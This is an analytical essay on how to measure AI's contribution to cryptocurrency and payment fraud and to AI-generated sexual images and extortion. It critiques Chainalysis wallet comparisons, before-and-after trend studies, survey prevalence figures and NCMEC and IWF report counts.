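Cryptocurrency payments can be used to compare offenders' incomes. Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments, can identify wallets belonging to scams and to sellers of face-swapping software, deepfake tools and language models. Many of these sellers are Chinese-language vendors on the messaging app Telegram. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026), given to the US Senate's committee on ageing, presents the company's comparison of scams with visible payments to such sellers and scams with none.

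| | Link to an AI seller | No visible link | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average taken per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven infers that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. That may be true, but the same figures could arise if AI had no effect.

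Suppose there are 1,000 operations, of which 104 are large and take $5 million each, and 896 are small and take $500,000 each. AI tools don't change these amounts. The large operations have the money and specialists to make use of the tools, so 60 of them buy some, compared with 40 of the small ones. The 100 buyers then average $3.2 million and the 900 others average $720,000. This gap is almost exactly the one Chainalysis found, but in this example it comes entirely from *selection*, a form of confounding in which larger operations are more likely to buy the tools.

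Other figures in Burns Koven's own testimony strongly suggest a selection effect. By a similar comparison, scams that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that use phishing kits, which are packages for building fake websites, are 688 times as effective. If a kit really multiplied a scammer's income by 688, it would be hard to explain why anyone went without one. Serious operations probably buy accounts, kits and AI. The marketplaces where AI sellers advertise also offer lists of potential victims, web hosting and money laundering, so a scam that pays an AI seller may owe its income to something else it bought there.

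The way Chainalysis detects purchases could add to the problem. Suppose each wallet that investigators have tied to a scam has a 2 per cent chance of showing a payment to an AI seller. An operation with two known wallets then has a 4 per cent chance of being classed as an AI scam, and one with 100 has an 87 per cent chance, even if both use AI to the same extent.

One error works in the opposite direction. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which the blockchain does not record. A compound that pays for ChatGPT by card would count as having no link to AI. If AI does raise takings, including these users in the comparison group makes its effect look smaller, but there is no reason to expect this to cancel out the selection bias.

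The share of losses attributable to AI depends on which of these explanations is right. It is 31 per cent if AI is involved in 40 per cent of losses and multiplies takings by 4.5, but zero if selection explains the whole gap.

Press accounts left out the uncertainty. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* reported that AI-enabled scams were "4.5 times more profitable" than traditional ones, although the testimony compares revenue, not profit. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) said that scammers' use of AI led to a 1,400 per cent surge in cases and $14 billion in losses. This is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, and the OECD does not treat it as an official view. In the testimony, $14 billion is the minimum taken by all cryptocurrency scams in 2025, and 1,400 per cent is the growth in impersonation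 scams, with or without AI.

Chainalysis could make a much better comparison with its existing data by following each operation over time. Suppose operations that buy AI tools took in $200,000 a month before their first purchase and $260,000 afterwards, while similar operations that had not yet bought any went from $200,000 to $240,000 over the same months. The estimated effect of AI would be an increase of about 8 per cent (260 ÷ 240 ≈ 1.08), instead of the 30 per cent from a simple before-and-after comparison. The data seem detailed enough for this, since Burns Koven reports a visible drop in payments to investment scams during the seven-day Chinese New Year holiday.

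The main weakness of this comparison would be that a gang might buy AI tools because it is about to expand. The analyst would therefore have to check that buyers weren't already growing faster than the other gangs before they bought. The dates on which AI companies ban accounts could provide a second test, if investigators can match a banned network to its wallets. A drop in takings after a ban would show how much more the scammers earned with that company's model than with whatever they switched to, so a network that immediately moved to another chatbot might show no drop.

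### When everyone uses AI

The interviews and company cases make it likely that most large scam compounds now use AI somewhere in their work. If all of them do, p in the formula for attributable share is 1 for this branch of fraud, and the share depends only on R, the factor by which AI multiplies takings. An R of 1.05 would make AI responsible for about 5 per cent of the compounds' takings, and an R of 1.25 for 20 per cent. We can't tell these two values apart using the forum posts, interviews, case reports or published wallet comparison.

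Wider adoption will make R harder to measure. Burns Koven expects virtually all scams to use AI to some degree before long. The few that don't will probably differ from the rest in other ways, perhaps being too small or badly run to adopt it, so comparing the two groups will be even less informative than it is now. Records from before a compound adopted AI may then be the best evidence of what it could earn without AI.

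## Estimating AI's effect on the total amount of fraud

Many national fraud totals go back further than ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so researchers can compare fraud before and after that date. It is harder to estimate how those totals would have changed without AI.

### Trends before and after 2022

The FBI's IC3 received 859,532 complaints in 2024 and 1,008,597 in 2025, an increase of 17 per cent. Reported losses rose by 26 per cent to $20.9 billion. But losses grew faster before ChatGPT, by 64 per cent in 2021 and 49 per cent in 2022, compared with 21, 33 and 26 per cent in the next three years. Between 2020 and 2025 the number of complaints rose by only 27 per cent, while the average loss per complaint almost quadrupled, from about $5,300 to $20,700.

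Losses that people aged 60 and over reported to the FTC rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, largely because of reported losses above $100,000. This rise also began before ChatGPT was released.

British figures have moved differently. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, separates *authorised* fraud, in which the offender tricks the victim into sending money, from *unauthorised* fraud, in which the offender uses the victim's card or account without permission. According to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims*, authorised losses were £576.4 million in 2025, the most since 2021, when they were £583.2 million. The table lists these losses alongside the FBI's totals, the Office for National Statistics' crime survey estimates and the card fraud losses in Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026).

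| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to IC3 | 2020 to 2022 | +145% |
| Losses reported to IC3 | 2022 to 2025 | +103% |
| Fraud incidents, England and Wales (survey) | Year to March 2017 to year to March 2024 | −6% |
| Fraud incidents, England and Wales (survey) | Year to March 2024 to year to June 2026 | +41% |
| Authorised fraud losses, UK | 2021 to 2024 | −17% |
| Authorised fraud losses, UK | 2024 to 2025 | +19% |
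| Card fraud losses, UK | 2019 to 2024 | −5% |
| Card fraud losses, UK | 2024 to 2025 | +0.4% |

Most of the increase in the survey came in a single year, when the estimate rose from 3.2 million incidents to 4.2 million. The latest rise, 11 per cent in the year to June 2026, came from bank and credit account fraud, which usually involves no conversation with the victim.

UK Finance also revises its British bank figures after publication. It first put authorised losses for 2024 at £450.7 million, TechRound reported at the time. It later reported growth of 19 per cent for 2025, which implies that it had raised the 2024 figure to about £484 million. Against the original figure, growth would have been 28 per cent. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance says that its series may be corrected in this way and that it has no comparable data on authorised fraud before 2020.

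These totals don't show how much of the growth in fraud AI has caused. Tennant, in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, notes that British fraud cases have risen by 31 per cent since 2023 and attributes the growth largely to criminals' use of AI. But only 248,070 of the 4.06 million cases in 2025, or 6 per cent, were authorised fraud. The rest were unauthorised, chiefly card fraud. UK Finance (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so one person can account for several. AI may help offenders get card details, for example by writing phishing emails, but the case count doesn't show how often this happens.

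### Other reasons for the growth

Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to IC3 in 2025, more than half the total. Scam compounds have supplied a large workforce for investment fraud, and social media helps them reach victims. The FTC says people of all ages report that investment scammers most often contact them through social media. In Britain, 66 per cent of authorised fraud starts on online platforms, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud* (2026). Instant bank transfers also leave victims less time to change their minds.

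Changes in reporting also affect the official figures. In December 2025, Report Fraud replaced Action Fraud in the UK. Direct reports rose by 15 per cent in the year to June 2026, and the Office for National Statistics attributes some of the increase to improvements in the reporting system. Information reports from UK Finance rose by 79 per cent, mainly because the service was working with more UK Finance members or working more closely with them. *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a record 220,000 cases filed with Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026. Cifas, the industry body that produced that figure, collects cases from its members, so the count can change when its membership changes.

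Refund rules could push fraud figures in either direction. Britain made reimbursement of authorised fraud mandatory on 7 October 2024, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025). Victims now have more reason to tell their bank, and some people may be less careful about paying, but banks have more reason to stop fraudulent payments.

These causes can overlap. Suppose a scammer uses a chatbot to write convincing English, and a victim sends $100,000 in cryptocurrency to the scammer's fake trading platform. If the victim would have kept all the money had either the chatbot or cryptocurrency been unavailable, the whole loss is attributable to each of them. Evidence that cryptocurrency explains most of the growth in fraud would therefore not show that AI's share is small.

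### Before and after ChatGPT

The simplest design extends the trend from before ChatGPT and treats any difference from it as the effect of AI. This assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. The table shows three predictions of the losses reported in 2025, all based on the FBI's totals for 2020 to 2022.

| Assumption about losses without AI | Predicted losses, 2025 | Implied uplift |
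|---|---|---|
| They stay at the 2022 level | $10.3bn | +$10.6bn |
| They keep rising by about $3 billion a year | $19.5bn | +$1.4bn |
| They keep rising by 57% a year | $39.6bn | −$18.7bn |

Depending on how one extends the earlier trend, AI caused half of the reported losses in 2025, caused 7 per cent of them, or prevented losses almost as large as those reported. Three years of earlier data can't show which estimate is right.

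McKinsey's *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity's new hook* reports that the number of detected phishing sites rose by 138 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, but it doesn't compare that rise with an earlier trend or say how much the number would have risen anyway.

The only published study to apply a formal before-and-after design appears to be by Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*. They used an *interrupted time series*, which fits one straight line to the weekly counts before an event and another to those after it:

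weekly count = a + b × weeks since the start + c × after + d × weeks since the event

Here "after" is 0 before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 1 from then on. The number c is the jump at the release, and d is the change in weekly growth.

They applied this to two websites. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and similar activity. Reported addresses jumped by 1.12 million a week, about 24 per cent above the earlier trend. On Chainabuse, where people report cryptocurrency scams, reports jumped by 722 a week, or about 76 per cent, and also grew faster after the release. In a model that allowed for the Bitcoin price and for the similarity between neighbouring weeks, the jump in Chainabuse reports remained statistically significant, but the faster growth did not.

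The Chainabuse result is hard to interpret because the site was new. TRM Labs' *TRM Announces Launch of Chainabuse* (2022) is dated 18 May 2022, while Luu and Samuel's data start in January 2021. For about 72 of the 100 weeks before ChatGPT's release, people could not have filed reports on the site as it later existed. Reports would have risen as more people heard of it, even if the number of scams had not changed.

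AbuseIPDB is a poor measure of fraud because most of what it covers involves attacks on computers. Its count also depends on how many server operators send in reports. A 24 per cent jump as soon as ChatGPT was released would be surprisingly quick, because offenders would have needed time to find uses for it. But fitting one straight line to the data before the release and another to the data after it can show a jump at the release date even if the increase came months later. Repeating the analysis with other dates would show whether 30 November stands out. Luu and Samuel say a control series that AI should not affect would help to rule out other explanations, but they did not use one. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions about causes.

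ChatGPT may have changed how many victims report. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1.1 million complaints to the CFPB and found a sharp increase in AI-written complaints after ChatGPT's release. It estimates that using a language model raised a complainant's chance of a favourable outcome by 6.9 percentage points. The study doesn't show that more people complained as a result. If they did, a before-and-after study would count the extra complaints as extra fraud.

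### Comparing types of scam

A comparison group lets researchers account for causes that affect all fraud. Chatbots and voice cloning should help most with scams that need a lot of writing or talking, such as romance fraud, and least with those that need little, such as using a stolen card number. Researchers can use *difference-in-differences* to compare the growth of the first group, the *exposed* scams, with that of the second. This method assumes that without AI, both groups would have grown by the same percentage.

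Suppose reports of exposed scams rise by 60 per cent, from 1,000 to 1,600, and reports of other scams rise by 30 per cent. At that 30 per cent rate, reports of exposed scams would have reached 1,300 without AI, so the estimated effect of AI is an increase of 23 per cent (1,600 ÷ 1,300 = 1.23).

If news stories about cloned voices also raised the reporting rate for exposed scams from 5 to 6 per cent, the 1,000 reports would represent 20,000 incidents and the 1,600 would represent 26,667. There would have been 26,000 incidents without AI, so AI would have increased the number by only about 3 per cent. Most of AI's apparent effect would then be due to the one-point rise in the reporting rate.

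UK Finance's figures allow a rough comparison of this kind, because authorised fraud depends on persuasion and much unauthorised fraud does not. Payment Expert (2026) reports that in 2025 authorised losses rose by 19 per cent while unauthorised losses fell by 5 per cent. Dividing 1.19 by 0.95 gives an apparent effect of 25 per cent. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 authorised losses rose by 22 per cent and unauthorised losses fell by 2 per cent, which gives an apparent effect of 24 per cent.

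The same calculation for 2024 gives a slightly negative effect. Authorised losses fell by 2 per cent that year, and Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* shows no change in the total, so unauthorised losses must have risen slightly. Offenders had chatbots in all of these years, but AI might have begun to matter only in 2025, as more of them learned to use it. However, 2025 was also the first full year of mandatory refunds, which apply to authorised fraud but not to card fraud, so the comparison can't separate AI's effect from that of the refunds.

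When gangs switch from one type of scam to another, the comparison can also count the switch as added fraud. In the worked example, suppose AI leads gangs to replace 100 of the other scams with 100 exposed ones, and the reporting rate stays the same. If both groups would otherwise have grown from 1,000 to 1,300, the other scams now reach 1,200 and the exposed scams 1,400. The comparison shows an effect of 17 per cent, although AI has added no fraud.

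Text-message scams allow a narrower comparison. Lu and Butler observed that scams asking the recipient to reply rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, while ChatGPT was spreading. Their screenshots go back to 2020, so they could test whether the gap between these scams and those that rely on a link grew faster after ChatGPT's release than before.

### Languages and outages

Before chatbots, foreign offenders who wrote decent English but poor Finnish had more trouble deceiving people in Finland than in Ireland. If AI removed that barrier, scams that rely on text should have grown faster in Finland than in Ireland. Comparing their growth with that of card fraud in each country would control for anything that raised all fraud in one country, such as a new payment app.

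Suppose card fraud rises by 20 per cent in both countries, while text scams rise by 80 per cent in Finland and 50 per cent in Ireland. Relative to card fraud, text scams have grown by a factor of 1.5 in Finland and 1.25 in Ireland. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2, an extra effect of 20 per cent in Finland. This assumes that, without AI, text scams would have grown by the same amount relative to card fraud in both countries. If AI also helps offenders in Ireland with scams in English, the estimate leaves out that help and understates AI's total effect.

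Offenders may not use the translation available to them. *ScamChatBot* (2024) describes an automated "victim" that wrote faulty English to people offering fake help with locked social media accounts. In an April 2024 test, 45 of 63 scammers carried on in English anyway, and 11 switched to another language, such as Spanish or German. A language comparison for this kind of scam would probably show little effect. The comparison would be more useful for investment and romance scams, because insiders at scam compounds describe using ChatGPT in several languages.

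Outages offer a way to study the compounds more directly. If ChatGPT stops working for four hours, a messaging platform could compare how many messages known scam accounts sent during those hours and at the same time on other days. This assumes that nothing else affected the scammers during the outage. According to Frank on Fraud, workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese AI models because of fears of government surveillance, and used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. Such workers may have few alternatives during an outage.

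The result would show only how much scammers depend on the tool from hour to hour. They might send the delayed messages that evening, and in a scam that takes weeks, a four-hour outage would hardly show in payments. Outages also affect potential victims. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* encourages people to paste suspicious messages into ChatGPT, and they can't do that while it is down.

New releases avoid some of these problems because the tools stay available. If a company launched a voice tool in some languages months before others, researchers could compare phone scams in the two groups of languages over those months. They would have to assume that offenders didn't already have an equally good tool from another company. No published study appears to have used languages, releases or outages to estimate how much fraud AI adds.

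### Bounds on AI's share

When researchers can't justify the assumptions behind a single estimate, they can calculate *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and weaker assumptions. *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026) cites earlier work that calculated bounds for the deterrent effect of the death penalty and for false answers in the English crime survey.

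The table shows the share of exposed scams attributable to AI, measured in incidents, for the worked example. In that example, reports of exposed scams rose by 60 per cent and reports of other scams rose by 30 per cent.

| Assumptions | Attributable share |
|---|---|
| AI did not reduce exposed scams | 0–100% |
| Also, exposed scams would not have declined without AI, and the reporting rate did not fall | 0–38% |
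| Also, exposed scams would have grown by 20 to 40% without AI, and the reporting rate rose from 5% to no more than 6% | 0–25% |
| As in the third row, but growth without AI was exactly 30% | 2.5–19% |
| As in the third row, but the reporting rate stayed at 5% | 12.5–25% |
| Growth without AI was exactly 30%, and the reporting rate stayed at 5% | 19% |

In this example, fixing the reporting rate halves the range in the third row and raises the minimum well above zero. Fixing the growth without AI helps less, so a study that measured the reporting rate before and after would be more useful here than one that found a slightly better comparison group. If exposed scams made up 40 per cent of all fraud incidents and AI had no effect on the rest, AI's share of all incidents would be 40 per cent of the values in the table, or 5 to 10 per cent in the fifth row.

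Bellert and colleagues try to estimate crime and reporting separately. Their method needs *instruments*, factors that change the chance of a crime without changing the chance that anyone reports it, or the reverse. Their preliminary results for cybercrime against companies in two Swiss cantons vary with the instruments used. In Zug, the estimated share of companies affected each month ranges from 2.4 to 10.8 per cent. In St Gallen it is at least 9.8 per cent, which would mean about 70 per cent of companies in a year if each month were independent. In a British survey that the Office for National Statistics cites, 19 per cent of businesses had been victims of cybercrime in the past year. The definitions of cybercrime may differ, but the gap is a reason to doubt the Swiss instruments.

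### The argument from a missing surge

If AI made fraud much easier, one would expect fraud to surge soon after offenders gained access to AI. In England and Wales, the survey estimate of fraud was lower for the year to March 2024 than for 2017, and British losses from authorised payment fraud fell in 2024. One could conclude from these declines that AI adds little to fraud.

Both measures rose in the later figures, which weakens this argument. A delay of a year or two is consistent with offenders adopting AI gradually, but also with an unrelated cause that began in 2024, so the rise doesn't establish an AI effect either.

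Even for years when fraud did not rise, the argument assumes that it would not have fallen without AI. According to Which?, UK Finance attributes the 20 per cent fall in authorised cases in 2024 to better detection technology and growing public awareness. If defences were improving that quickly, losses might have fallen further without AI. Some of those defences also use AI, so when the total is flat, AI may still have enabled some fraud (a positive gross uplift) while preventing at least as much (a net uplift of zero or less).

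The British data limit how much this reply can explain. Authorised losses fell from £583 million in 2021 to about £484 million in 2024, after the correction. If AI had doubled the 2024 losses, they would have been £242 million without it, 58 per cent below the 2021 level. Defences would have had to more than halve losses in three years, which seems unlikely. But if AI accounted for 8 per cent of the 2024 losses, they would have been about £446 million without it, 24 per cent below 2021. If AI had no effect, the fall without it would be the 17 per cent observed. Nobody knows the effect of the defences well enough to say whether they cut losses by 17 or 24 per cent. The absence of a surge is therefore good evidence against a very large uplift and almost no evidence against a modest one.

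Counts of attempted fraud could help separate the effect of stronger attacks from that of stronger defences. TechRound reports that banks stopped £1.45 billion of fraud in 2024, or 67p in every pound attempted, and Payment Expert gives £1.68 billion and 70p for 2025. These figures appear to cover only unauthorised fraud, since adding authorised losses would make the shares much lower. They imply that attempts rose by about 10 per cent in value while losses fell by 5 per cent, so better defences hid an increase in attempts. AI did not necessarily cause that increase. Banks can't produce a similar count for authorised fraud, because they never see the conversations that end before the victim tries to pay.

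## AI-generated sexual images and extortion

Most people who lose money to fraud eventually notice the loss. But a person whose face is put into a sexual image may never learn that the image exists if it stays on the maker's phone or in a private chat.

Victimisation surveys can correct for victims who know about the images but don't report them, but not for victims who never find out. Suppose offenders make AI-generated sexual images of 1,000 people in a year, of whom 300 find out and 60 tell an authority. A perfect survey would find the 300 and put the reporting rate at 20 per cent. Multiplying the 60 reports by five then gives an estimate of 300 victims, when the true number is 1,000 and the true reporting rate is 6 per cent.

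### Surveys of victims

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025) reports a mid-2023 survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, drawn from online panels with quotas for age, gender and region. Eight per cent said that, since they turned 18, someone had made an image without their permission in which their face or body was "digitally altered" to look nude or sexual.

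That question covers any editing software and, for older respondents, several decades. Respondents who said yes were then asked whether the image was a video and, if so, whether it was a deepfake, meaning realistic content made or altered with AI. Only 1.2 per cent of all respondents said someone had made a deepfake of them. *Engagement in Deepfake Pornography* (2026) cites a figure of 2.2 per cent, which also counts people who had a deepfake shared or faced a threat to share one. Both figures leave out AI-made still pictures.

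A newer British survey found a much higher rate. For *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025. Paul, a journalist at the broadcaster LBC, reports that 7 per cent said they had been depicted in a sexual or intimate deepfake, and that 51 per cent of those had told the police. In a population of about 49 million, that would mean 3.4 million victims and 1.7 million police reports. That many reports would have overwhelmed the police, so some of the roughly 120 people who said yes probably misunderstood the question or answered carelessly.

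UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) covers teenagers in 11 countries. It reports that at least 1.2 million children "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Researchers estimated this total by interviewing about 11,000 children in household surveys and scaling up the results using population and internet-use data. In the worst-affected countries the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 of the 1,000 children interviewed in each, so with sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 5 per cent.

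| Survey | Sample | What respondents reported | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries, 2023 | Digitally altered sexual image, since age 18 | 8.0% |
| Same survey | Same | Deepfake video made, shared or threatened, since age 18 | 2.2% |
| Desroches and colleagues | 1,700 people aged 16+, England and Wales, 2025 | Depicted in a sexual or intimate deepfake | 7% |
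| UNICEF | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 in each of 11 countries | Images turned into sexual deepfakes, past year | Up to 4% |

### Asking offenders and bystanders

The people who make or see an image can report it in a survey even if the person depicted can't. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which 3.2 per cent admitted making, sharing or threatening to share AI-generated sexual images of another adult without permission. The rate was 6.1 per cent in the UK and 2.6 per cent in the US.

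Comparing surveys of offenders and victims could show how many victims don't know that images of them were made. If 3 per cent of adults had each made images of two other adults, with no overlap, 6 per cent of adults would have been depicted. If only 2 per cent reported this in a victim survey, two thirds of victims would be unaware. The published surveys can't be used for this calculation because they cover different countries and years. Researchers would also need to know how many people each offender targeted and how often several offenders chose the same celebrity.

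Offender surveys also help interpret an unexpected result in the victim data. More men than women (9.4 against 6.6 per cent) told Umbach and colleagues that someone had made an altered image of them, although most sexual deepfakes found online depict women. Careless answers could explain this, but offenders in the three-country survey also reported sharing images of men more often than images of women, so the images on public websites may differ from those that circulate among acquaintances.

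It is harder to estimate the number of victims from bystander figures. In the British survey, 14 per cent of respondents had viewed a sexual deepfake of someone they knew, but an image of one victim sent to 30 classmates creates 30 bystanders. The same problem affects a poll of 4,300 secondary school teachers in England, described in The Christian Institute's *One in six UK adults report seeing deepfake porn*. About one in ten knew of pupils making sexual deepfake videos, but several teachers may have been thinking of the same case.

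### What the child-protection counts measure

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires US companies to report such material when they become aware of it. According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

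Most of the last jump came from Amazon AI Services, which submitted 1.1 million of the reports after scanning data for training AI models. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, explains that the reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies tick for different reasons. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 of the 485,000 AI-related reports. For six months, news coverage presented the total as a surge in AI-generated images. Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. They were matches to known abuse images of real children, and some of those matches were wrong. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026) quotes the company saying that its "over-inclusive threshold" produced many false positives.

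| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 (minimum) |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, without usable details | 1.1 million |
| Users who used AI to alter or engage with an abuse file, without text prompts | 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but unclear what | 133,000 |
| Users who tried to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and text | 30,000 |
| Abuse images in other training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse images | 7,000 |
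| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 |

Excluding Amazon's reports, at least 330,000 remain, about five times the total for 2024. Misuse probably grew, but these numbers can't measure by how much. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says five companies filed more than 75 per cent of all reports, so one company's new scanner can change the national trend.

A new legal duty can do the same. After Congress required platforms to report child sex trafficking, those reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC attributes the increase to the law.

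Companies also miss AI images. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 files as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000, so companies labelled at most about 7 per cent of the AI-generated files. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated material. Dividing the number of files by the number of victims would be meaningless, because one child can appear in thousands of files and most of the children remain unidentified.

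Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, find and assess abuse images. The IWF's figures for the rise in AI-generated material in 2025 vary widely with the unit counted. The rise was 14 per cent in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 154 per cent in *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154% in a year* (2026) and 26,362 per cent in *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*.

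| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,040 | 8,029 | +14% |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | +26,362% |
| Still images | about 7,030 | 4,586 | −35% |

(The 2024 figures for images are worked back from the 14 per cent rise.)

The number of still images then rose again. Analysts assessed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), a news report by bdnews24. This was 40 per cent more than in all of 2025, a low year. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total would be about 1.8 times the 2024 total. A few large finds could account for much of the rise, since the IWF notes that some creators make large sets of images of the same child.

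The IWF's Report Remove service, where British children can ask for help with images of themselves, comes closer to counting victims. *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (IWF, 2026) gives 397 reports in 2025 that included images the child believed were faked, and 420 in the first half of 2026. The 397 were about 21 per cent of the 1,894 submissions listed in the IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. The option to mark an image as faked was new in 2025 and covers any kind of editing. Children can also report an image only if they know about both it and the service. In a country with 4 million teenagers, if even 1 per cent were victims, there would be 40,000 of them, about a hundred times as many as reported.

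### Is the uplift larger than in fraud?

People faked photographs long before AI, but faking a convincing sexual image took skill and time. Suppose 50 people would spend an evening making one, but 1,000 would make one if AI cut the time to a minute. AI then raises the number of images from 50 to 1,000, so 95 per cent of them are attributable to it.

Offenders' motives support this argument. In the three-country survey, the most common reasons for making images were experimenting with the technology and showing off, and people who shared them mostly said they did it as a joke. Few people would learn photo editing for these reasons. Offenders also avoid the bottlenecks that limit fraud, because they don't need to persuade the victim, find a bank account to receive money or get a payment past a bank.

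The same survey gives a rough baseline. Besides the 3.2 per cent who had used AI, 1.4 per cent had made, shared or threatened to share altered images without it. If the two groups don't overlap and none of the AI users would have acted without AI, AI accounts for about 70 per cent of these offenders. If half of the AI users would otherwise have used ordinary editing software, AI's share falls to about 35 per cent. These are shares of offenders, not of images or harm, and a few offenders could make most of the images.

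There is also evidence against a large uplift. The 8 per cent in the ten-country survey suggests that altered images were already common in 2023, although some were probably AI-made stills. Offenders most often targeted current or former partners, and 22 per cent of those who made images wanted to destroy the person's reputation. Someone with that aim has other means, such as real photographs. In the ten-country survey, 12.3 per cent of adults said someone had shared or shown a sexual image of them without permission.

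IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 1 per cent of the still images of child abuse recorded in 2025 were AI-generated. Even if none of these would have existed without AI, they added only about 1 per cent to what the analysts found. The true share may be higher, because some AI images now look like ordinary photographs. In a count of images, a new picture of a child who was never abused before also carries the same weight as another copy of an old one.

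NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), a statement from Britain's police chiefs, says such content is thought to have increased by 1,780 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Without the starting count, that percentage doesn't show how much content was added.

AI has probably added a larger share of fabricated sexual images than of fraud losses. It may not have added as large a share of all image-based sexual abuse, because some offenders would otherwise have used real pictures. How much harm AI has added also depends on whether an image counts as harmful when nobody else sees it. Some respondents in the ten-country survey said they had suffered no harm because their images never spread, while UNICEF considers any child whose image is used a direct victim.

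### Extortion with fabricated images

An extortionist has to contact the victim, so the victim knows about the threat and a survey could in principle count it. But victims have strong reasons to stay silent about fabricated images. They may fear that nobody will believe the image is fake, or that reporting it will lead more people to see it. In the ten-country survey, 30.9 per cent of victims of all types of image abuse had told nobody, and 14.3 per cent had told only friends, family or someone else informally. Another 38.8 per cent had gone to the police or an online safety agency, or had asked a website or search engine to remove the content. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* describes interviews in which victims said they got little or no recourse even after going to the police.

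NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender fabricated one. However, its count of financial sextortion reports, which rose 37 per cent to 137 a day in 2025, doesn't separate fabricated pictures from real ones. The IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* gives a record number of British cases, 95 per cent of which involved boys, but that count doesn't separate them either. The FBI labelled 2 per cent of extortion complaints in 2025 as AI-related, but victims may not know how an offender made a picture.

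In the three-country survey, 0.3 per cent of adults admitted threatening to share altered images that did not exist, so the baseline without AI has to include payments made in response to bluffs. Suppose offenders approach 1,000 people, 100 send a real picture and 20 of those 100 pay. With AI, the offenders also fabricate pictures of the other 900, and 9 of those people pay. AI appears to account for 9 of the 29 payments, or 31 per cent. If 4 of the 9 would have paid after a bluff, AI's share falls to 5 of 29, or 17 per cent. It could fall further if people who sent real pictures refuse to pay because they can now say the pictures are fake.

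Financial loss is also a poor measure of this harm. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who have killed themselves after financial sextortion, and neither a loss total nor a later survey would include them.

### Matching lists without exposing victims

Overlapping lists can be used to estimate the number of unknown victims only if they record people, but most records of sexual images and extortion are of files. NCMEC's Take It Down service, for example, turns an image into a *hash*, a code that lets platforms recognise copies of it. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering 273,000 images and videos. Fifty pictures of one child produce 50 hashes, and every newly generated picture adds another. Matching hashes across lists could therefore at best estimate the number of files in circulation.

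The lists are also linked, because NCMEC shares more than 12 million hashes with 78 companies. A company often finds an image because NCMEC already has it, which would make the estimate too low.

To match people, someone would have to attach names or faces to sexual images. Victims can use Take It Down anonymously, and some might stay away if they knew researchers would link their submissions to police files. A leak of the combined records could expose them to the harm they were trying to prevent. Researchers might also identify people who didn't know an image of them existed, and would have to decide whether to tell them.

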